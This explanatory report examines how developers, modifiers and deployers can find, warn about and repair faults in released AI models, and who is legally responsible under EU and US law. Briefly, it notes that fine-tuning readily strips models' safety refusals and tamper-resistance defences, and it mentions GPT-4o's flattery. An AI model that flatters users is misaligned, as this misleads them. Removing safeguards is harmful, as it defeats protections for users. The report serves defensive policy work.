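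### Training that resists tampering

Some researchers try to train models so that later fine-tuning cannot easily remove their safeguards. Papers introducing these defences often report that they withstand fine-tuning on thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples, but independent testers usually break them more easily. In a March 2026 review, Casper and colleagues reported that the best defence under independent testing lasted only several hundred steps of fine-tuning. The longer-lasting defences tended to make the model less knowledgeable or less fluent.

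Measuring a defence by the number of training steps needed to break it can make it sound stronger than it is. Even thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars, so an attacker may find it harder to collect suitable training data than to run the training. Such a defence might stop a curious teenager or keep a contractor from accidentally removing a model's refusals, but it is unlikely to stop a professional team.

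A defence strong enough to block all retraining would preserve a model's faults along with its safeguards. The clinic's contractor had to retrain the X-ray model to adapt it, and somebody may have to retrain it again to repair it. The defence would therefore have to block harmful changes but allow useful ones, even though both can involve the same weights.

Few developers report using these safeguards. Casper and colleagues examined the technical documents of ten widely downloaded families of language models from 2025. The documents for six mentioned selecting training data for safety, though some of these passages were about later safety training rather than the original training text. None mentioned training to resist tampering. Only OpenAI reported testing what happened when someone deliberately fine-tuned its model, gpt-oss, to be harmful. The other developers may have done more than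 they reported, but a deployer choosing between these models could not tell.

### Finding the copies

A developer who wants to warn the owners of derivatives first has to find those derivatives, but many uploaders do not say which model they started from. One kind of test compares the answers of two models to see whether they are related. *Witness Overlap* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) applied an existing test of this kind to 176 language models. The test recognised 146 of 160 true derivatives and wrongly flagged one of 2,400 unrelated pairs.

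Even at this accuracy, searching all of Hugging Face for derivatives of IBM's Granite 3.1 would produce many false matches. At one error in 2,400, the test would flag about 775 unrelated models among the 1.86 million that Laufer and colleagues counted. It would also find about 133 of Granite's 146 declared derivatives, so only about 15% of the flagged models would be derivatives. The error rate is uncertain because it is based on a single error, and IBM could reduce the false matches by first ruling out models of the wrong size or type. Somebody would still have to check the results before sending out warnings.

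Which model came first also matters. If the tutor's mathematics lessons introduced a fault into the homework app's model, the fault may affect everything made from the tutor's version, but not OpenAI's original. Most measures of similarity cannot show which model came first, because they give the same result when the two models are swapped.

*Witness Overlap* solves this with a third model from the same family. In a simplified example where each model has only two weights, the parent is at (0, 0), and two people have fine-tuned it into children at (1, 0) and (0, 1). The directions from the parent to the two children are at right angles, so the cosine of the angle between them is 0. From the child at (1, 0), the directions to the parent and the other child are 45 degrees apart, so the cosine is 0.71. The model with the lower cosine is therefore probably the parent. In real language models,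 the cosine averaged 0.02 from the parent and 0.55 from a child.

The method identified the parent in 95.3% of cases with one extra model for comparison, and in 99.4% with all available relatives. It also worked well on models whose weights had been rounded to save memory. It failed most often when two people had fine-tuned a model in similar ways, or when one had changed it much less than the other. It could usually trace a merged model back to the original, but it was not designed to identify the models that had been combined. Telling a parent and child from two children of the same parent was harder, with a balanced accuracy of 82.4%. The researchers took the true relationships from public model descriptions, which may contain mistakes, and did not test the method on models whose origin had been deliberately disguised.

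*Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory* (Shang, Li and colleagues, 2026) treats the problem as a dispute over ownership. Its method combines the knowledge in the suspected child model with the changes that fine-tuning appears to have made, and checks whether the combination matches the parent. In tests on small image classifiers, the similarity scores clustered at 0.83 to 0.88 for a parent and child, 0.54 to 0.57 for a grandparent, and 0.39 to 0.45 for a great-grandparent. Unrelated models mostly scored below 0.2. If the score kept falling by about a quarter with each generation, a sixth-generation descendant would look unrelated, and some lines on Hugging Face reach nearly 40 generations. The method also requires the weights of both models and information from the parent's owner. A court might be able to get these for one disputed model, but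 nobody could get them for thousands.

A developer can instead hide a mark in the weights before release. Casper and colleagues report that common changes such as compression, fine-tuning and merging can make existing marks undetectable. The AI Security Institute compares methods for tracing models to fingerprinting in criminal investigations, because both are useful even though people can evade them with some effort. It thinks the main obstacle is getting the websites that distribute models to adopt these methods.

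Most of these methods require a copy of the weights, and the rest require someone to query the model. None of them can find the clinic's model, because it is on a computer that nobody outside the clinic can reach.

### Warning the owners

Tracing a model on Hugging Face identifies the account that uploaded it, but not the people who use it. A warning can reach those users only if it is somewhere they or their software will look.

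A public registry could list each model's parent, its known faults, the versions affected and whom to contact. Hugging Face's labels already include some of this information. If IBM reported a fault in Granite 3.1, the website could show a warning on the pages of all 146 declared derivatives, marked "not yet checked" until someone had tested them. This would take little work, but it would produce some false alarms because fine-tuning may have removed the fault. Derivatives without labels would also get no warning, and people who never revisit a model's page would not see it.

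A program such as Ollama could automatically compare each installed model with a list of faulty ones and show a warning when it starts. This is easy for exact copies, because the program can compute a short code from each file and look it up in the list. But changing a single weight changes the code, so the check would not recognise the contractor's adapted model. It could do so only if the contractor had recorded the original model's name in the file and the program looked for it there.

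An advisory about a learned fault also has to include more information than an advisory about a security flaw. A programmer may only need to know that version 2 has the flaw and version 3 does not. The clinic would need to know which X-ray machines the fault affects, how many pneumonias the model misses on images from them, and what to do until a repair exists. A warning not to use the model with images from specific machines would help the two doctors more than a patch they cannot install.

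No one can publish an advisory until someone reports the fault. Casper and colleagues note that many open developers support research and take part in programmes that reward people for finding flaws. But some major developers do not consistently promise to refrain from legal action against people who test their models in good faith, and some put legal or technical obstacles in their way. This may discourage the outsiders whom supporters of open models rely on to find faults.

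### Releasing a model in stages

A developer can also delay the point at which it can no longer withdraw a model. It can host the model first, then give the weights to a small group of testers, and publish them only if no serious problems turn up. A week of hosting would have been enough to discover the flattery in GPT-4o, and OpenAI could still have withdrawn the model from everyone.

How long the hosted stage should last depends on how rare the fault is. If users report it once in every N conversations, the chance of hearing nothing in n conversations is about

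e^(−n/N)

If a fault produces an average of one report in every N conversations, the chance of receiving no reports falls to about 5% after 3N conversations. Three million conversations would therefore probably be enough to reveal a fault that produces one report per million. A popular model could reach that number within hours, while a specialised medical model might never reach it.

Hosting cannot reveal faults that arise only later. The clinic's model worked well for a year before the new machine arrived, and few developers would wait that long. Ordinary hosting also doesn't show what happens when people modify the weights. Letting customers fine-tune the hosted model, as some companies already do, would reveal more. Casper and colleagues suggest placing few restrictions on the fine-tuning data at this stage, so the developer sees realistic misuse while it can still shut the service down.

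A developer can also let people run part of a model themselves by keeping some layers on its own computers, tying the model to particular hardware, or encrypting the weights so that they work only with the developer's help. None of these methods is ready for wide use. If the developer keeps some layers, its computers and the user's have to exchange data for every word, which slows the model down, and attackers can reconstruct the missing part if it is small. Special hardware is expensive. Current encryption methods can handle models with tens of millions of weights, but the smaller MedGemma model has about four billion.

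Staged release also carries a commercial risk, because a rival may publish its weights first. Casper and colleagues found no mention of staged release in the technical documents for the ten families of language models they examined.

If a developer finds a fault after publishing the weights, it can stop new downloads and offer a better version. The AI Security Institute points out that a good replacement can make the faulty model obsolete sooner. People who download the model for the first time will then get the repaired version, even if they never hear about the fault. Programs that automatically fetch the latest file will get it too, unless a programmer has set them to use a specific version.

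### Owners who do not know or do not care

A patch for a downloaded model helps only if its owner hears about it, installs it, and has a model on which it works. Suppose half of the owners hear about a patch, 60% of those install it, and it works on five models in eight. The last figure is optimistic, since it counts every small Llama derivative that did not get worse in the November tests. The other two are guesses. The share of copies repaired is then

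0.5 × 0.6 × 0.625 ≈ 0.19

or 19 in a hundred. If researchers improved the patch until it worked on every derivative, the share would rise to 30%. If everyone heard about the existing patch instead, it would rise to about 38%. With these figures, a developer would gain more from better warnings than from a better patch. Some owners will never update whatever anyone tells them, so even perfect warnings and a perfect patch would leave 40 copies in a hundred unrepaired.

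Data filtering avoids this problem because every copy already has the protection, but the developer has to foresee the danger. TRACE also avoids it, because the host applies the patch, but customers give up control of the weights. That may suit a company without technical staff, but it doesn't suit the East African farmers who need a model that works without a signal.

Owners of downloaded models can also agree to updates in advance. The clinic could have let its software install each new version of the X-ray model automatically, without the doctors reading any warnings. But the new version would have replaced the contractor's changes unless it came as a patch, and bad updates would have been installed automatically too. If the contractor had set up an automatic test on a few hundred stored X-rays before leaving, it could have caught the worst updates.

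Many people use a model through someone else, which makes repairs easier. The homework company, for example, needs to install a patch only once to protect all its pupils. A developer with limited time should probably contact such companies and the popular repackagers first. Those contacts would not have helped the clinic, which had its own copy.

Warnings and patches don't stop people from deliberately removing a model's safeguards, but filtering and tamper-resistant training at least make this harder.

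## Who is legally obliged to correct a fault

Suppose the clinic is in the European Union, and the model misses a pneumonia that puts a patient in intensive care. A developer published the model, a contractor fine-tuned it, and the clinic used it. EU law gives most of the duties to the system's "provider", which could be any of the three.

### Who counts as the provider

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets its strictest rules for high-risk systems. These include AI medical devices that an outside body must assess before sale, which covers most software that helps with diagnosis. According to the marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a provider is anyone who develops an AI system, or has one developed, and supplies it or puts it into service under their own name, whether or not they charge for it.

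A developer that offered a finished product for reading chest X-rays would be its provider. But the developer of a model like MedGemma, which users are supposed to adapt and validate before using, can argue that it supplied only a component.

The contractor is the most likely provider. According to the European Commission's *Article 25* page, anyone who changes an AI system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk, or makes a "substantial modification" to a system that was already high-risk, takes on the provider's duties. A modification is substantial if the original provider's assessment did not foresee it and it either affects compliance with the Act's requirements or changes the system's purpose. Turning a general model for medical images into a pneumonia detector changes its purpose, but fine-tuning an approved pneumonia detector on local X-rays is harder to classify.

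The clinic could also be the provider, because it had the system developed and put it into service for its own use. If it did so under its own name, the two doctors may have taken on a manufacturer's duties without knowing it.

When someone else becomes the provider, the original provider is no longer responsible for that particular system. It must still give the new provider technical documentation, information about known failure modes, and access for testing, unless it has clearly stated that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. A sentence in the terms of use might therefore be enough to free the developer of the clinic's model from any duty to help.

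Free release also reduces a developer's duties. The Act exempts AI systems released under free and open-source licences unless someone supplies them or puts them into service as high-risk systems, or they fall under its prohibitions or transparency rules. The exemption helps the developer of a general model, but not a contractor who builds an X-ray tool from it.

Under separate rules, providers of general-purpose models, such as large language models, must document them for the authorities and for companies that build on them. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that open-source providers are exempt unless their model poses a "systemic risk", which the Act presumes above a certain amount of training computation. Exempt providers must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data, but a clinic would not learn of a fault from either.

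Someone who fine-tunes a general-purpose model becomes its provider only if the fine-tuning takes more than a third of the computing used to train the original. The amount of computing is easy to measure, but it is a poor guide to how much a modification can damage a model. If the original took 10²³ operations, the Commission's rough threshold for calling a model general-purpose, a graphics processor performing 400 trillion operations a second would need about 2.6 years to reach a third of that. Yet Seth and colleagues considerably weakened a medical model's refusals with just 8,000 conversations.

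Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) advises companies to settle responsibilities by contract, because it is not always clear who has to comply after a model is modified. But people who download a free model rarely negotiate a contract with its developer.

### What has to happen after a fault appears

The table shows who has each duty in the clinic's case once the AI Act's high-risk rules apply. The last row concerns compensation, which comes under separate laws.

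| Task | Who has the duty | What happens at the clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor | The provider, using data from deployers and other sources; the deployer also watches the system in use | The contractor has left, and the doctors see about five pneumonias a month |
| Report | The deployer, to the provider and the authorities; the provider, to the authorities | Nobody recognises the missed cases as a pattern |
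| Repair | The provider | The contractor is gone, and the developer may owe nothing |
| Warn | The provider, to distributors and deployers | Nobody has a list of clinics with related models |
| Pay | The manufacturer or a substantial modifier, and possibly the clinic | The contractor may have neither money nor insurance |

The European Commission's *Article 20* page sets out the main duty to repair. A provider that has reason to think its high-risk system breaks the rules must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, and inform the deployers. The Act defines a recall as any measure "aiming to achieve" a system's return or disablement. A provider might therefore comply by seriously trying to recall a downloaded model, even if many copies stayed in use.

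The duty to correct a fault begins only once someone notices it. Under Article 72 of the EU AI Act, providers must actively collect data on how their systems perform throughout their lifetime. The European Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish a template for the monitoring plan. The template could specify which figures to collect, but a small clinic may still see too few pneumonia cases for those figures to reveal a fault.

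The clinic must also assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor it according to the instructions, and stop using it if it has reason to think the system is dangerous, as the European Commission's *Article 26* explains. It must also ensure that any input data it controls are relevant and representative for the system's purpose. The clinic chose the new X-ray machine, so it may have breached this last duty, although the doctors had no obvious reason to think that a machine's contrast could be a legal matter.

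Deployers must keep the system's logs for a suitable period of at least six months. If the clinic deleted its logs after six months, it would have records of fewer than half the pneumonia cases it needs to detect a decline in its model's performance.

Outside medicine, the European Commission's *Article 73* requires providers to report serious incidents within 15 days of learning about them. The limit is ten days if someone has died, and two days for widespread infringements and serious disruption of critical infrastructure. Providers must also tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could hide the cause. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 30* describes draft guidance under which a deployer takes over the reporting duty if the provider does not answer within 24 hours. Incidents can then be reported even if the provider has disappeared, but the deployer may know little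 about the system.

For medical devices, the AI Act requires reports only of breaches of fundamental rights, such as unlawful discrimination. Injuries come under the EU's medical device law, which requires manufacturers to monitor their products, report serious incidents and correct faults. Both laws rely mainly on there being a manufacturer that someone can find.

*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) identifies another gap, which is that the Act does not appear to require someone who modifies a system to tell the original provider. The developer of the clinic's model could discover a serious fault and have no way of knowing that the contractor had used the model. Schnurr wrote the paper for CERRE, a Brussels think tank, in a series supported by companies including Apple and Microsoft, which would have to comply with any stricter rules. The gap exists regardless of who supported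 the series, and it would make any warning system harder to run.

It can also be unclear which system has changed. Schnurr gives the example of a hospital that uses software from four companies. One program estimates a patient's risk before surgery, and another uses the estimate to decide how readily to raise an alarm afterwards. The company that makes the first program improves its estimates for elderly patients, following a plan that its assessment already covered. The alarm program, which its maker tested with the old estimates, may then miss patients who are getting worse. The hospital's software has a new fault, although neither company has made a substantial modification.

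### When the EU rules apply

These duties have not yet taken effect for the clinic, because an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them. That law entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives 2 December 2027 as the start date for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those that rank job applicants, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, including medical devices.

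Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* specifies that the delay applies to the first three sections of the chapter on high-risk AI. The articles on monitoring and incident reports are in another chapter, but they can have little effect until the delay ends because they depend on the postponed definition of a high-risk system.

Systems already in use by those dates are mostly exempt unless someone significantly changes their design. The clinic could therefore keep using its faulty model without the Act's new duties, whereas those duties might apply if it thoroughly repaired the model after August 2028. The exemption spares owners from reassessing every old system, but it also gives them a reason to leave those systems unchanged.

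The rules for medical devices may change again. Team-NB, an association of organisations that assess medical devices, notes that the Omnibus left these devices directly under the AI Act's requirements. But Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* describes a December 2025 Commission proposal to make device law the main framework. Osborne Clarke explains that the Act's high-risk requirements would no longer apply directly to the devices under that proposal.

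### Approval for planned changes

A repair can be a substantial modification, and the provider must then have the system reassessed. If this took six months and a hundred clinics with the new X-ray machine kept using the faulty model in the meantime, they would miss about 300 more pneumonias than with a working model. The clinics could avoid these extra misses if someone told them not to use the model on images from that machine.

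EU product rules treat software repairs as maintenance if they do not affect compliance. Schnurr warns that defining a "substantial" change too broadly would discourage companies from improving their systems. He would exempt routine updates but consider a periodic check on whether many small ones had added up to a large change. Under the Act, changes that a provider described in its original assessment do not count as substantial, including changes from continued learning within limits the provider set.

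The United States has a more developed version of this for medical devices. Since 2022, US law has allowed the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to approve a "predetermined change control plan" together with a device. In the plan, the manufacturer describes the changes it expects to make, how it will develop and test them, and how they could affect the device's risks and benefits. It can then make those changes without another application, as long as it follows the plan.

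A plan for the clinic's model could allow retraining for new X-ray machines. It might require the retrained model to catch at least 170 of 200 confirmed pneumonia cases from each new machine before release. A repaired model with 90% sensitivity would pass about 99% of the time, while one still at 80% would pass about 5% of the time. The manufacturer could then release a good repair as soon as it had enough cases to test it, and would have less opportunity to choose a convenient test afterwards.

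Such a plan covers only changes the manufacturer foresaw and makes itself. The FDA would not have reviewed the contractor's modifications, and an update that passed the manufacturer's test could still fail on the contractor's version.

### Security updates

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act is stricter about security flaws. It covers most hardware and software sold in the EU but excludes medical devices and road vehicles, which have their own rules. So it could apply to a walking robot or a commercial program for running models, but not to the clinic's X-ray system.

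Since 11 September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers to report flaws that attackers are actively exploiting. According to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page, they have 24 hours to send an early warning, 72 hours to send a full notification, and 14 days after a fix is available to send a final report. They submit these through the *Single Reporting Platform (SRP)* run by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. Addleshaw Goddard's *CRA reporting obligations* notes that the duty includes products that manufacturers no longer support, although they do not have to search those products for flaws.

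For products sold from 11 December 2027, manufacturers must also deal with security flaws for at least five years, or for the product's expected life if that is shorter, according to the copy of the law on Springlex (2024). The law also requires updates to install automatically where suitable, unless the user opts out. Automatic updates could do more than faster reminders because they would reach many owners who would otherwise never update.

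The law also requires a manufacturer that finds a flaw in a component, including an open-source one, to tell whoever maintains it and share any fix. The AI Act has no equivalent for faults a model learns in training. If the contractor discovered that the original model missed pneumonias, a similar rule would require it to tell the developer, who could warn others.

The Cyber Resilience Act defines a "vulnerability" as a weakness that a cyber threat can exploit. A robot that mistakes a child for a chair may have no such weakness, so its maker could meet every deadline in the Act without correcting the fault. Other product safety rules would have to cover that fault.

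### Recalls in the United States

US vehicle law shows what a recall requires. A manufacturer that determines its cars have a safety defect must tell the regulator, NHTSA, within five working days and normally notify the owners within another 60 days. It must repair the cars free of charge for up to 15 years after their first sale and report the number repaired each quarter for six quarters. If the manufacturer refuses to act, NHTSA can order a recall.

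Car recalls depend on state registration records, which give manufacturers the names and addresses of most current owners, including people who bought second-hand. Waymo didn't need these records for its recalls, because it owned the cars. Nobody has to register a copy of an AI model, and a compulsory register of every download would be intrusive and easy to evade. A register of models in medical use would be much smaller and probably worth creating.

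The FDA also oversees medical device recalls, most of which manufacturers start themselves. Tinglong Dai of Johns Hopkins University and colleagues studied 950 AI medical devices that the FDA had authorised by November 2024. They reported in *JAMA Health Forum* in 2025 that 60 of them had been involved in 182 recalls. Diagnostic or measurement errors caused 109 of the recalls, and about 43% of all the recalls came within a year of authorisation.

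So about 6% of the devices had a recall. The other 94% may also have had faults, because companies recall only devices whose faults somebody has found. Publicly traded companies made about half of the devices but accounted for more than 90% of the recalls. Their devices may have had more faults, but these companies may also have had more users and more staff to investigate complaints. The study could not include models like the clinic's, because they never go through the FDA.

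US hospitals must report deaths and serious injuries that a device may have caused, but doctors' offices are exempt. If the clinic were in the United States, it would probably count as a doctor's office. The exemption spares small practices paperwork, but it leaves the FDA with less information about the places that are least able to monitor a model.

### Who pays for the harm

The patient in intensive care may seek compensation under the new EU Product Liability Directive, which applies to products supplied after 9 December 2026 and explicitly treats software, including AI, as a product. Injured people must show that a product was defective and caused their injury, but not that anyone was careless. If technical complexity makes this excessively difficult, a court can presume the defect or the causal link once the claimant has shown that it is likely.

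The clinic's model has been in use for more than a year, so the previous directive, from 1985, applies to it. Lawyers have long disagreed about whether that directive covers downloaded software.

Manufacturers can usually avoid liability for a defect that appeared only after they supplied the product. Under the new directive, they lose this defence if the defect comes from a missing safety update and the product was still within their control, which can include being able to send it updates. The directive does not oblige anyone to provide updates, but manufacturers that neglect them may have to compensate people for the resulting damage. A manufacturer is generally not liable for an owner's failure to install an update it supplied.

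This gives the maker of a connected fleet a strong reason to keep repairing its products. The developer of a downloaded model, however, can argue that it lost control when the clinic saved the file. Courts will have to decide whether a developer still has control if it offers a newer version on a website or through a program that can download it.

Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control is liable as if they had made it. The directive excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, but a business that builds such software into its own product is still liable. Under the new rules, a contractor who sold the clinic an adapted model could therefore have to pay for a fault in weights the contractor never changed.

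The contractor would have a reasonable defence, because the model worked on the old machine's images and the clinic changed the machine. The outcome could depend largely on whether the contractor had warned the doctors to test the model again after such a change. Even if a court held the contractor liable, a one-person business might be unable to pay. The patient could also sue the clinic for negligence under national law, but would have to show that the doctors had been careless.

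### Who should bear the burden

The strongest reason for holding developers responsible is that they can test a model before release and prepare one repair for many users. In *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, MacCarthy (2026) argues that developers should have to reduce foreseeable risks whether or not they publish the weights. He rejects the objection that users can remove safeguards from open models, because they can also remove them from closed models, for example by fine-tuning. This is a good reason to require safeguards, but the developer of a closed model can withdraw an altered version that it hosts.

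MacCarthy would ban models that fail their assessments and enforce the ban through websites such as Hugging Face and companies that rent out computing power. The ban could make a dangerous model much harder to get, especially for ordinary businesses. It would not help the clinic, which runs its own copy on its own computer. In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) prefer to act earlier, by allowing the release of advanced models only when credible evidence shows that developers can manage the risks. They doubt that licence terms are enough, and cite reports that people used Meta's models for Chinese military purposes although the licence prohibited it.

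The main objection to putting the whole burden on developers is that they would be responsible for changes they cannot see or prevent. Some would stop publishing models, and the farmers who use them to diagnose cassava diseases without a phone signal would lose a useful tool. A more limited duty that doesn't require control over anyone's copy would be easier to justify. The law could require companies that publish models to accept reports of faults, disclose the faults they confirm, and announce when they will stop making repairs.

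Modifiers know what they changed and can easily compare the two versions while they still have both. They are therefore the right people to test for faults their changes introduce, and to that extent the AI Act's approach is sensible. But many modifiers are individuals or small firms that cannot afford years of monitoring, and they may disappear long before the system does. Strict liability could also deter the people a clinic needs to repair its model. The law could at least require a contractor to leave behind the original file, a record of the changes and a set of test cases, so that someone else can take over.

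Deployers choose where to use a system, know when they have bought a new X-ray machine, and are the only ones who see what happens to the patients. But many of them cannot detect a fault, even if the law requires them to. Many hospitals do not monitor most of their predictive models, and few two-doctor clinics are likely to do better. A duty to detect a ten-point fall in sensitivity would mostly produce paperwork. The law could more realistically require a clinic to record which model it uses, report changes in its equipment, and stop using the model when warned about it.

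A public service could detect faults better than any of them. It could pool the clinics' counts of the pneumonias each machine caught and missed, test repairs, and send a technician to places that have none. Health authorities already collect reports on the side effects of medicines in a similar way, because a single doctor sees too few cases.

The main objection is that taxpayers would pay to find faults in private companies' products, and the companies might then test less themselves. A fee on commercial suppliers would solve part of this problem, but it would raise nothing from models that developers give away, such as the clinic's. The public would have to pay for monitoring those models or accept that nobody monitors them.
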